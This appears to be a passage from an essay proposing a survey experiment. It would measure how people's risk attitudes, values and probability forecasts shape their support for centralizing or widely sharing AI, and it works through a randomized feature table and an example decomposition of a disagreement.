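A better test could build on the worked example. Researchers would give everyone the same table of probabilities, replace the utilities with randomly varied descriptions, and ask whether the government should centralize AI or diffuse it.

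| Feature | One version | Other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted benefits | New medicines arrive one year late | New medicines arrive ten years late |
| Lasting tyranny | Mostly leaves people's private lives alone | Imprisons and tortures many people |
| Catastrophe | Kills 1% of people | Kills 15% of people |
| Present policy | AI is centralized | AI is widely shared |

The last row tests for status quo bias. If researchers assign each row independently, half the respondents see each version of every feature. With about 780 respondents, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a feature that raises support for diffusion from 50% to 60%.

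This would show whether changes in the outcomes affect people's choices, but respondents' own values affect them too. To measure those values, the researchers could use the version of Ramsey's coin tosses that works for risk-averse people. Suppose a respondent's answers show that she places some outcome M halfway in utility between the best outcome and the worst. The researchers then ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be as good to her as getting M for certain. If she maximizes expected utility, she will say 50%. If her risk function is r(p) = p², she will say about 71%. Her answer measures her risk attitude separately from her utilities. To measure ambiguity attitude, the researchers could tell half of the respondents that the chance of catastrophe under diffusion is in the range 2–8%, instead of telling them it is 5%.

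Finally, they would ask for each respondent's own probabilities and calculate how much of a real disagreement comes from each source. Suppose one person values restricted benefits at 97 and puts the chance of catastrophe under diffusion at 5%, while another puts these at 98 and 6%. With the example's other numbers, the first favours diffusing by 0.65 and the second favours centralizing by 1.30. The forecasts account for 1.00 of the 1.95 difference between them, and the values for 0.95. The first person would switch if she adopted either the second's forecast or the second's value, but the second would switch only after adopting both of the first's.

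The main difficulty is that respondents may not believe the table. Someone who reads "5%" but thinks the chance is 20% will look unusually cautious. The researchers could check whether people's own probabilities still predict their choices when they are supposed to use the table's. If so, some of the apparent difference in values is a difference in forecasts.

A random sample would show what divides the public, which may not be what divides the people who shape AI policy. To study that second group, the researchers should also recruit supporters of open weights and supporters of a single controlled project, selecting them by the policy they favour before asking how likely they think a catastrophe is.
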